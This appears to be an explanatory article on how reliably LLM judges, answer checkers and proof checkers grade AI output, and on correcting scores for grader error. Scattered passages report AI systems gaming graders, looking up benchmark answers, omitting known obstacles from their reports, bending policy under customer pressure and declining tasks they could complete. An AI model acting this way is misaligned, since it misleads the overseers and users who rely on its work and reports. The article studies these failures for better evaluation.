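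Zhao and colleagues also compared the rankings from these votes. The judge's ranking correlated moderately with the experts' on coverage (0.55) and more weakly on support for claims (0.44), and they conclude that the judge handles coverage better. The agreement rates suggest a different reading. On support for claims, the experts agreed with one another no more often than with the judge, so the criterion itself may be hard to apply. On coverage and overall usefulness, the experts mostly agreed with one another but the judge often disagreed with them, which is stronger evidence that the judge is at fault. The first column counts half a mark whenever the experts chose neither draft, so small differences between the columns mean little.

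Using one model to check another can mislead, because two judges can agree when they have the same preferences. The last column shows that Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed on support for claims 74.7% of the time, far more often than Qwen3-235B agreed with the experts.

Models can also share gaps in their knowledge. Li and colleagues note that a GPT judge may miss errors in medical text that GPT models consistently fail to recognise. Of the 134 studies in their review, 90 used OpenAI models as judges. In the Korean study, GPT-4o graded its own answers but passed only about 3% of the wrong ones. It had the official reply for comparison, which may have limited the problem, but the study did not test GPT-4o without it.

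### Ways to improve a judge

The most direct remedy for missing evidence is a judge that can look for it, like those that You and colleagues survey. Such a judge records the result of each check and uses it to choose the next one or give a verdict. The gains were uneven in the survey's comparison. But its three benchmarks mainly measure whether a judge prefers the same answers as people do, so the comparison may undervalue a judge that is good at finding evidence.

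Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a search that finds the right document could help a judge. Having that document raised balanced accuracy by about 20 points on the labelled claims. When the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. But when the researchers substituted a source from a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so a search that returns the wrong page may be worse than no search.

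Even giving the judge the right source helped little in some cases, raising balanced accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9% on dialogues and from 68.9% to 70.0% on summaries of long documents. One simple change, numbering the sentences in the source and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint, cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In medicine, only six of the 134 studies gave the judge evidence from a search.

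Some evaluators split the rubric and have the judge consider one criterion at a time. This makes it harder for good style to raise the mark for accuracy. According to Tech Times, a method that scores several dimensions separately reduced the bias in Yang and colleagues' study by 31.5% on average. A cut of that size would leave a bias of ten percentage points at almost seven. Scoring criteria separately isn't enough, because Zhao and colleagues ran their judge once for each criterion and it still ranked the human drafts near the bottom.

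Examples from experts helped much more. Zhao and colleagues built a second version of their judge, LitJudge, and gave it similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts. Its correlation with the experts' ranking rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on overall usefulness and from 0.44 to 0.67 on support for claims. Randomly chosen examples helped less, so the gain came partly from choosing relevant ones. The examples and test cases came from the same set of 500 comparisons, but the improvement also held in areas of AI research left out of the examples. A judge trained on experts' past choices risks also copying their preference for familiar styles and fashionable topics.

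Panels of judges work well if their members make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges passes 20% of wrong answers, independently of the others. A majority vote would pass

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%.

If all three judges always made the same mistakes, the panel would still pass 20%. The agreement between Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that real panels fall in between, even when the models come from different companies. In Li and colleagues' review, panels had some of the highest rates of agreement with experts. A three-model panel reached 90% on answers about lung cancer care, and a four-model panel reached 96% on multiple-choice questions based on medical guidelines. These tasks were also well defined and had clear rubrics, which may partly explain the high agreement.

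Evaluators can also let a judge answer "unknown" and send those cases to a person. The closest evidence comes from models answering questions rather than judging answers. Chae and colleagues wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that require two legal documents, then withheld one document and offered "cannot be determined" as an option. GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time, and the four other models chose it 43 to 54% of the time. When GPT-4o had both documents, it still declined to answer 13% of the questions. If judges behave similarly, an "unknown" option would catch some unsupported verdicts, miss many others, and send people some cases that the judge could have decided.

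In these studies, using a stronger model as the judge helped in some conditions and not in others. When the three judges in Kumar and colleagues' study had to locate errors in long answers without the source, they scored between 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 is perfect. With the source, they scored between 0.34 and 0.48, so the choice of judge mattered more. On the 1,100 labelled claims, the choice of judge made almost no difference, with or without the source. The newest judge in these studies is Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra that Cognition tested in October 2026.

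## Mathematical work graded by final answer, by judge and by proof checker

Suppose a student has to solve (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4. The student writes that either x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4, and concludes that x is 1 or −2. These are the only two solutions, but the method is wrong. If two numbers multiply to zero, one of them must be zero, but two numbers can multiply to 4 without either being 4, as 2 and 2 do. If the right-hand side were 6, the same method would give 3 and −4, and both would be wrong.

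Software that compares final answers would give the student full marks. An LLM judge that reads the working might flag the first line, or it might accept the argument because it resembles a standard method and reaches the right answer. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof against the rules of logic, would reject the first line because the rule behind it is false. Mathematics is a good subject for comparing these three kinds of grader because evaluators can use all of them on it and experts can usually settle which verdict was right.

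Comparing final answers takes the least work, and it works best when a question has a single answer that is hard to guess. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But a model can improve its odds by working out a few small cases, spotting a pattern and extending it without proving anything. A proof problem has no final answer to compare, because the conclusion is already in the question.

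### University proofs

Grading a proof requires following its argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models grade proofs, using 272 problems from ten fields of university mathematics. Five models wrote the proofs, and 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They used a scale from 0 to 1 and counted 0.9 as a pass, which allows small gaps in the explanation but not in the logic. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs, using rubrics the experts had revised.

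The table compares three of the judges with the experts. The approximate figures follow from the others.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Unacceptable proofs passed | Acceptable proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. The experts passed about 68 of every 100 proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 59 of those 68 and 13 of the 32 that the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 62 and 12, so it agreed with the experts more often in both groups, even though its overall pass rate was further from theirs.

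How much the models inflated scores depended on the field. In the field where each model's scores were most inflated, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the work 0.18 above the experts, DeepSeek-V3 0.20, Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.36. Across all fields, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.901 and the experts' 0.795. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did, perhaps because the experts allowed routine steps to be left out.

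As judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick were most generous in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. This is partly because the models they graded were weak in combinatorics, and a judge that passes a fixed share of bad proofs inflates scores most where bad proofs are most common. Experts, for example, passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs for 100% of the differential equations problems and 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. A developer who relied on a lenient judge would therefore underestimate how much a model's ability varies between fields.

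Favouritism towards their own model family doesn't explain the judges' leniency. After controlling for proof quality, Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges scored proofs from their own family between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher than other proofs.

One of the graph-theory problems shows how a judge can miss a fault that an expert considers serious. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that don't cross. The lines divide the page into regions, counting the outside as one. The graph's dual has a point in each region and, for every original line, a new line joining the points on either side of it. The dual has as many regions as the original graph has points only if the original graph is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece. A triangle is connected and has three points, and its dual has three regions. Two separate triangles have six points in total, but their dual has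 only five regions.

All five models' proofs omitted the assumption that the graph was connected, and the expert gave each 0.5. A judge gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its structure without mentioning the missing condition. The paper names this judge as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is not among its seven judges. The argument looks correct for the graphs people usually draw, so a reader has to think of a graph in two pieces to see the gap.

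Other failures were obvious. When a model timed out, its answer sometimes contained only the question and an error message. The experts gave these answers 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting". Because these scores are below the pass threshold of 0.9, they raise a model's average without changing its pass rate.

Judges also graded wrongly when the question itself contained a mistake. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. The experts gave the attempts 0, but nearly every judge gave 0.9 to proofs that relied on invented algebraic facts. In another problem, half of the statement was false, and some models gave a valid counterexample to that half. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample but gave only 0.75, because the question had asked for a proof.

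Giving the judges a stricter rubric, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of the unacceptable proofs instead of 38.0%, and failed slightly more of the acceptable ones. Llama 4 Maverick still passed 72.1% of the unacceptable proofs. However, the experts had graded with the original rubric, so some of the extra rejections may have been correct under the stricter one.

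### Marks that survive a fatal error

Giving half marks to an error message is an extreme case of a wider problem with partial credit. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI judges 224 answers that high-school students had written in real exams, along with reference answers and step-by-step rubrics. Qwen 3.5 Plus differed from the expert's score by two or more marks on 26.3% of the answers, Gemini 3 Pro on 28.7%, GPT-5.2 on 41.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 48.7%. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, the two people's marks matched on 82% of them and never differed by two or more.

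Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's grades were that far off. In the largest group, 26 answers, the model misjudged the severity of errors, often giving partial credit after a calculation mistake for reasoning that the answer didn't contain. Exam markers sometimes reward correct work that follows from an earlier mistake, but only if the student wrote it down. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layouts.

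The same judges did better on AI-written answers to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of large errors fell to 12.8%, although DeepSeek-V3.2's fell only to 43.4%. Handwriting and untidy presentation don't seem to be the main reason, because when the researchers rewrote 72 badly graded student answers in a standard style, the judge was still at least two marks out on 64 of them. They suggest that students make more varied mistakes than models do, and that these are harder for judges to follow. The study covers only 14 problems, but it suggests that a judge that does well on AI-written answers may still mark students' work badly.

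Marking schemes can make the problem worse. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

One problem is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The correct solution pairs people with groups of neighbouring cupcakes, using Hall's theorem, which gives the conditions under which everyone can have a suitable match. One of the altered solutions paired people with single cupcakes instead. Hall's theorem then had no bearing on the problem, and everything after it failed, so the experts gave the solution 0. Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for the faulty definition but awarded full marks for the two later parts of the scheme. Its most common grade over 16 attempts was 6.

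A majority vote couldn't correct this, because most of the attempts made the same mistake. Across the whole set, all 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions.

Three of the smaller models graded less accurately with a reference solution and marking scheme than without them. When Kimi-K2.5 was given only a cupcake problem and a worthless solution to it, it listed six major faults and gave the solution an average score of 0.69. When it also had the marking scheme, it gave the same solution 7 every time. A marking scheme describes the steps of a correct proof, so a wrong proof that uses the same theorems in the same order will match it closely.

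Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement between graders with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. The two experts scored 0.76 against each other. Larger models generally benefited from a reference solution and a marking scheme, but even with both, no judge reached 0.70 against the experts.

One fix is to write the dependence into the scheme, so that solutions earn no points for applying Hall's theorem to the wrong objects. Ospanov and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, in which the model argued for each grade from 0 to 7 in turn and then rated how convincing each argument was. For the cupcake solution, it rated the argument for 0 highest. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. When two arguments are equally convincing, the method chooses the lower grade, which helps on a set of mostly faulty solutions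 but could be unfair to better ones.

### A judge that agreed with medalists

Another study from October 2026, *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026), had a much better result. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade thousands of AI-written Olympiad proofs, giving the model a reference solution to each problem. To check its grading, medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad graded 50 of the proofs without seeing its scores. The medalists and the model agreed on whether the proof was acceptable in 48 cases. In the other two, the model failed a proof that the medalists passed.

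The judge passed 36 of the 50 proofs, and the medalists accepted all 36. In QEDBench, the experts rejected about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed. At that rate, the chance of all 36 proofs being acceptable would be less than 0.2%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

The reference solutions probably helped. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a system that works without them. A model writes a proof, a second copy of the model criticises it, and the first revises it until the second accepts it. On 28 of 30 Olympiad-style problems, this system produced a solution that its own grader scored 7 out of 7 five times. A grader that had a reference solution judged most of those solutions completely wrong. Repeated revision had made the proofs more likely to pass the system's grader without making them correct, which Dang and colleagues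 traced to a loophole in the grader's instructions.

But the judges in the student and cupcake studies had reference solutions as well, so a reference can't be the whole explanation. The work that Hasan and colleagues graded may have been easier to judge. Olympiad problems are self-contained, whereas a university proof can depend on a textbook condition such as connectedness. The researchers also left out geometry, because models often turn it into algebra too long for people to check. Strong AI models wrote the proofs, so they contained neither students' idiosyncratic mistakes nor errors planted to mislead the judge.

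The scoring rules also helped. GPT-5.6 Sol could give only 0, 5, 6 or 7, and 5 or more counted as a pass. With no scores from 1 to 4, it could not add up points for the sound parts of a flawed proof. The low pass mark also hid disagreements. The judge and the medalists gave the same score to only 30 of the 50 proofs, and the judge's score was lower on the other 20. If only a 7 had counted as a pass, they would have agreed on pass or fail for 37 proofs instead of 48. Simplifying the verdict doesn't always make a judge stricter, though. Gonzalez and colleagues asked their judges for only a pass or fail and found the same pattern of leniency.

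GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the judges in the other studies. Because the studies differ in all these respects at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. Having GPT-5.6 Sol grade the QEDBench proofs, with and without reference solutions, would help separate the effects.

The audit also contains few bad proofs, because the medalists rejected only 12 of the 50. Even if those 12 had been a random sample of unacceptable proofs, a judge that caught all of them could still have a false-pass rate as high as 22%.

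### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker removes the need to decide how strict a judge should be. The best known is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and every step of the proof must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a rule of logic. If any step doesn't, Lean rejects the whole proof, however confidently it is worded.

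Lean's main library, Mathlib, includes the rule that when a product is zero, one of the factors is zero. The student who solved (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 would have needed a similar rule for 4, which nobody could prove in Lean because 2 × 2 is a counterexample. Lean would likewise have rejected every attempted proof of the false algebra statement in QEDBench, provided the statement had been translated correctly.

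Such a check also works on proofs that are far too long for people to read. Someone reading one line per second without a break would need almost four months to read a proof of ten million lines of Lean, and would probably miss some errors. Lean would apply the same rules to every line.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean checks that a proof supports its statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. Suppose someone enters the student's equation into Lean and declares x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean will accept a proof that x = 1 is the only solution. The proof is correct, but it leaves out the solution −2, which isn't a natural number. Subtraction also works differently, since Lean defines 2 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers.

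A misstated theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. The Riemann hypothesis states that all points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If someone wrote the statement so that it covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1, it would be easy to prove, because there aren't any. Lean would accept the proof, but it would establish nothing about the Riemann hypothesis.

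Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for QEDBench but decided against it, partly because a model that has to translate a problem into Lean may prove a weaker or different statement. An expert has to compare the two versions to detect this. Models at the time also struggled to write Lean proofs at the benchmark's level.

Translation can also hide a fault in the original argument. The student's two solutions were correct, so a model translating the work could replace the false rule with a sound argument without flagging the change. Lean would then accept a proof that the student never wrote. This would be fine for someone who only wanted to know whether the answer was right, but it would be a false pass for a teacher grading the student's reasoning.

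Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, gave seven participants six problems with written proofs and asked them to translate both the problems and the proofs into Lean. Participants could run Lean throughout to check their proofs, but Lean could not check whether their statement matched the original problem. To decide which translations were correct, the researchers had three experienced Lean users grade the statements and proofs by hand.

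Participants could use AI tools on three of the six problems, and this raised their chance of a correct translation by 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 50). One participant valued the statements that AI tools suggested "even if the formalizations are wrong", because they pointed to useful definitions in the library. Using wrong suggestions this way requires enough knowledge to recognise the errors. The participant who relied most heavily on AI had little experience of Lean or mathematics, and solved only one of the six problems. This is one person in a very small study, and the tools dated from mid-2025. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a user who can't read the statement still couldn't catch the ones that remain.

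People who check statements can also make mistakes. Collins and colleagues had only one grader mark each problem, so their study can't show how often two graders would have disagreed, and they describe their standard of accuracy as inherently subjective. But checking statements takes much less reading than checking whole proofs. Even for a proof of ten million lines, people would need to check only the statement and the definitions it relies on. For a benchmark like QEDBench, they would have to do this for each of the 272 problems.

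## What is lost between the full record and the reported score

Lean's verdict on a proof is extremely reliable, but it is only a pass or a fail. Someone who knows only that Lean rejected a proof can't tell whether the author mistyped a symbol or relied on a false theorem. Most evaluations also average hundreds or thousands of such verdicts into a single percentage.

### From a transcript to a headline

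The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a test of nine models on 71 cybersecurity challenges. In each challenge, an agent had to find a secret string of text, called a flag. Every model attempted every challenge ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long.

The grader used almost none of those words, because it checked only whether the agent had submitted the right flag. The institute's headline figure was pass@10, the share of challenges solved at least once in ten attempts, so one success counted as much as ten. The newest model from each of two developers reached 55%, two to four times the share for models from early 2024.

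A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what anyone can learn from the later stages. Let Q be whatever a reader wants to know about the trials, such as why so many failed. If T is the set of transcripts, V the verdicts and S the score, then

I(Q; S) ≤ I(Q; V) ≤ I(Q; T),

where I(Q; T) is the number of bits by which seeing T reduces uncertainty about Q, on average. In words, processing a record can't add information about Q that the record did not contain. Because the evaluators calculate the score from the verdicts alone, no statistical method can recover what the grader discarded. They have to go back to the transcripts or collect new evidence.

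The verdicts contain everything needed to count the flags a model found, so the loss matters only when a reader uses the score to answer a different question, such as whether the model is safe to deploy.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information about a trial, and it carries that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. If a system passes 80% of the time, the average is 0.72 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08. The institute had 710 verdicts for each model, or up to 710 bits. The number of challenges solved has 72 possible values (0 to 71), so it carries at most 6.2 bits. The one-bit limit still applies when an LLM judge reads the whole transcript but returns only a pass or a fail.

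### Two systems that score 80%

Suppose an insurer tests two systems on 1,000 customer questions about policy coverage. Both answer 800 correctly. On the other 200, System A responds "I don't know" and refers the customer to staff, while System B gives a wrong answer in the same confident tone as its correct ones. Suppose a referral costs the insurer $5 and a wrong answer costs it $100 on average.

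| | Score | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers | Cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 80% | 200 | 0 | 100% | $1,000 |
| **System B** | 80% | 0 | 200 | 80% | $20,000 |

If the two systems fail the same 200 questions, even their complete lists of verdicts are identical, so the insurer needs the extra columns to tell them apart. A third system with 850 correct answers and 150 wrong ones would rank above both on a leaderboard, but its failures would cost $15,000.

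A benchmark score can hide how an agent failed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting it. In their transcripts, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card.

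Declining too often is also a fault, and a system that declined all 1,000 questions would never give a wrong answer, so evaluators need to report all these columns together. On AssistantBench, one of the nine benchmarks, agents are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 declined some of the tasks even after finding the information it needed. Refusals can also be miscounted. AssistantBench agents are supposed to leave the answer blank when they can't find the information, but the software running them included different instructions, so some models explained why they were declining and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

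On τ-bench's airline tasks, reporting the severity of failures reveals a difference between two models with similar pass rates. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed a task five times out of five at similar rates, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often. An airline would want to know about a difference of that size, although an LLM judge identified the violations and 13 tasks are too few for a precise ratio.

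### Ranking models without finding the bad answers

Averages can also hide a judge's mistakes. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 law-exam questions and 276 prompts based on real Chinese court judgments. For each real-case prompt, the model had to support or oppose the court's treatment of one issue and choose the relevant law itself. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared exam answers with a reference answer and scored the case analyses on their citations, adherence to the facts and instructions, and reasoning.

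Two practising lawyers independently scored all the models' answers to ten of the real-case prompts, 280 answers in total. Other reviewers scored 2,240 exam answers. The table shows how closely the judge's scores correlated with theirs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Single answers | Averages by model | Rank order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exam answers** | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
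| **Real cases** | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.31 means the judge's scores account for only about 10% of the variation in the lawyers' scores. Averaging by model raises the correlation because some of the judge's errors cancel out.

In an extreme case, a judge can score models correctly without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Say 80 of one model's 100 answers are acceptable, and 60 of another's. The judge favors the first model's prose, so it passes a random 80% of that model's answers and 60% of the other's. Both scores and the ranking are correct, but on average the judge passes 16 of the first model's 20 unacceptable answers and 24 of the second's 40. A law firm could use these scores to choose a model, but it couldn't use the judge to check each answer before sending it to a client.

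The LegalScope judge did much better on exam answers than on real cases, where even its ranking of the models was only fair. The 0.70 is probably due in large part to one weak model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which both the judge and the lawyers placed far below the rest. The judge ranked GPT-5.5's high-reasoning setting first, with 92.8 out of 100 across all 276 prompts. The lawyers gave it 77.9 on their ten prompts, which placed it ninth. Han and colleagues hid the models' names but can't rule out that GPT-5.5, as the judge, favoured its own style. Not every disagreement is an error by the judge, since the lawyers also differed from each other.

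A close match between averages doesn't show that a judge is accurate, as with DeepSeek-V3's pass rate on the university proofs. The judge gave 200 answers an average of 76.8 under the first version of the real-case rubric, close to one lawyer's 75.5. But almost 80% of its marks were 3s or 4s out of 4, and the strongest models were nearing the maximum. Han and colleagues replaced that rubric, and under the final version the judge's average for the same answers was 71.3, further from the lawyer's.

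### What the transcripts revealed

Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on a data analysis test, and the newer one scored nine points higher, according to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which is based on a talk Buleandra gave. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. These clauses happened to avoid a defect in the software that ran the evaluation. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

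Running more tasks would not have exposed the problem, because the two models did behave differently. It would only have narrowed the margin of error around a nine-point gap that looked like a gain in ability. Arize sells tools for inspecting transcripts and has an interest in telling such stories, but the case shows why a significance test can't replace finding out what caused a difference.

Some information is lost earlier, when an agent writes its own report. Suppose an agent has to total the sales in twelve monthly files but can't find the one for March. It adds up the other eleven and presents the result as the annual total. The transcript contains the error message, but a grader that reads only the report won't see it.

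OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the finding from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. On most alignment tests, the two models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A single score averaged over all the alignment tests could have hidden this decline.

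In the cybersecurity test, the transcripts showed that some of the failures behind one model's low score were refusals. About 30% of the attempts by this model, which the UK AI Security Institute calls B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded each refused attempt as a failure, although B4 had never tried to solve the challenge. The institute concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the challenges it had refused.

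Other models gave up only after an initial attempt, declaring the challenge impossible or asking the user for help. One sent a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Better instructions might have kept some of these models working, so their scores may understate what they could do.

Transcripts can also expose faults in the tasks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for τ-bench airline tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. LLM judges then read the transcripts alongside the reference answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

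Without the faulty tasks, the average rate at which 13 models passed a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models had passed, on average, only 1.6% of the faulty tasks five times out of five. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails raises the average, so the increase alone doesn't show that the corrected score is fairer. The argument for the corrected score depends on the faults that the researchers confirmed by hand.

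### Keeping more of the record

Storing transcripts is the cheapest remedy. Kapoor and colleagues kept transcripts of all 21,730 of their agent runs, which total about 2.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). At roughly four characters per token, that is about 10 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Publishing transcripts is harder because they can contain personal data or trade secrets, and future models may learn the answers from them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

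A useful record also includes the agent's full instructions, the material the grader saw, and the grader's rubric and reasons. Arize recommends having an LLM judge cite the passage behind each verdict, so that a person can check it without rereading everything. This makes the judge's output longer and more expensive. The judge's reasons can also be misleading. The judge in RUMBA sometimes gave verdicts that didn't follow from its reasoning.

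Reporting types of failure takes little extra work once someone has defined them. Four categories, such as correct, declined, wrong and stopped by a technical fault, can carry up to two bits per trial, compared with one for a pass/fail score. The last category would be large in some tests. On three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though it didn't necessarily cause the failure. Severity is harder to define because it depends on where the system will be used. An airline, for example, can estimate the cost of an improper refund better than a benchmark designer can.

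Evaluators can record how an agent worked without grading every step. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of actions, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. But it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

Reading every transcript is rarely possible. If each of the institute's 6,390 transcripts were 10,000 words long, reading them at 250 words a minute would take one person about 4,260 hours, or more than two working years. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling at random or choosing the transcripts most likely to reveal a problem, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that stopped near a time or length limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Choosing transcripts this way is good for finding faults, but estimating how common they are requires a random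 sample.

Once someone has noticed a problem, they can run a simple search for it across thousands of transcripts. The institute's researchers noticed B4's refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts, then measured how common the refusals were by plotting transcript lengths and searching for stock phrases. Finding less predictable behaviour calls for an AI model that can read the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used one to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks and found eight cases in which an agent had looked up a test's answers online. At September 2025 prices, reading all 2.5 billion tokens once would have cost about $3,100 with GPT-5 or $37,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, compared with about $40,000 for running the agents.

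Kirgis and colleagues defend spending a fixed evaluation budget on reading transcripts instead of running more tasks. They argue that a close reading of a few transcripts reveals more than extra runs do, and the LIMIT case supports this. An AI model that reads transcripts will make mistakes, but they argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task. A developer who only needs a more precise score may still do better with more tasks.

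Rare failures are the hardest to search for. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain a dangerous action, and that a search flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. A person then has to read 244 transcripts, of which 45 are dangerous. The other five dangerous transcripts are among the 9,756 that the search did not flag, and a random check of 100 of those would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one.

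## Correcting a score for the grader's mistakes

The search in the last example flagged 244 of 10,000 transcripts, almost five times the 50 that were dangerous. But evaluators can recover the right number if they know that the search flags 90% of dangerous transcripts and 2% of harmless ones. It would flag 200 transcripts if none were dangerous. Each dangerous transcript raises the expected count by 0.88, because it has a 90% chance of being flagged instead of a 2% chance. Dividing the other 44 flags by 0.88 gives 50 dangerous transcripts. Evaluators can correct a pass rate in the same way.

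### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let t be the true share of acceptable answers and p the share that the grader passes. Let q₁ be the grader's sensitivity (the share of acceptable answers it passes) and q₀ its specificity (the share of unacceptable answers it fails). The pass rate combines correct passes and false passes:

p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t).

Collecting the terms in t gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)t + (1 − q₀), and solving for t gives

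t = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. People and the judge both grade a calibration set to estimate q₁ and q₀. The evaluator then puts those estimates and the judge's pass rate on the full test into the formula.

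Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are acceptable, and too low when more are. They simulated 10,000 evaluations for each of 21 true rates of acceptable answers, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers in each evaluation. For most of those rates, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate. The interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

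The formula also shows that a grader with fixed error rates makes the gap between two systems look smaller than it is. One extra percentage point of acceptable answers adds only q₀ + q₁ − 1 points to the score, which is 0.6 points for this judge.

### Two systems with different errors

A grader's error rates change when a new system makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right answers and fails 95% of obvious errors but only 30% of subtle ones. An older system, A, makes mostly obvious errors. Its replacement, B, has eliminated most of those but makes more of the subtle ones.

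| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 70% |
| Obvious errors | 30% | 5% |
| Subtle errors | 10% | 25% |
| **Pass rate** | **65.5%** | **84.25%** |
| Wrong answers as a share of passes | 13% | 21% |
| Grader's specificity | 0.79 | 0.41 |

System A's pass rate is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 30 + 0.70 × 10 = 65.5%, and the same calculation gives 84.25% for B. B's true accuracy is 10 points higher than A's, but its pass rate is almost 19 points higher. If the grader's specificity had stayed at 0.79 for B, the gap in pass rates would have been only about 7 points. The answers that pass are also more likely to be wrong if they come from B.

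The grader applies the same standard to both systems, but its specificity falls from 0.79 to 0.41 because most of B's errors are of the kind it tends to miss. If the developer calibrated the grader on A and reuses those figures for B, the correction gives

t = (0.8425 + 0.7875 − 1)/(0.7875 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 85%.

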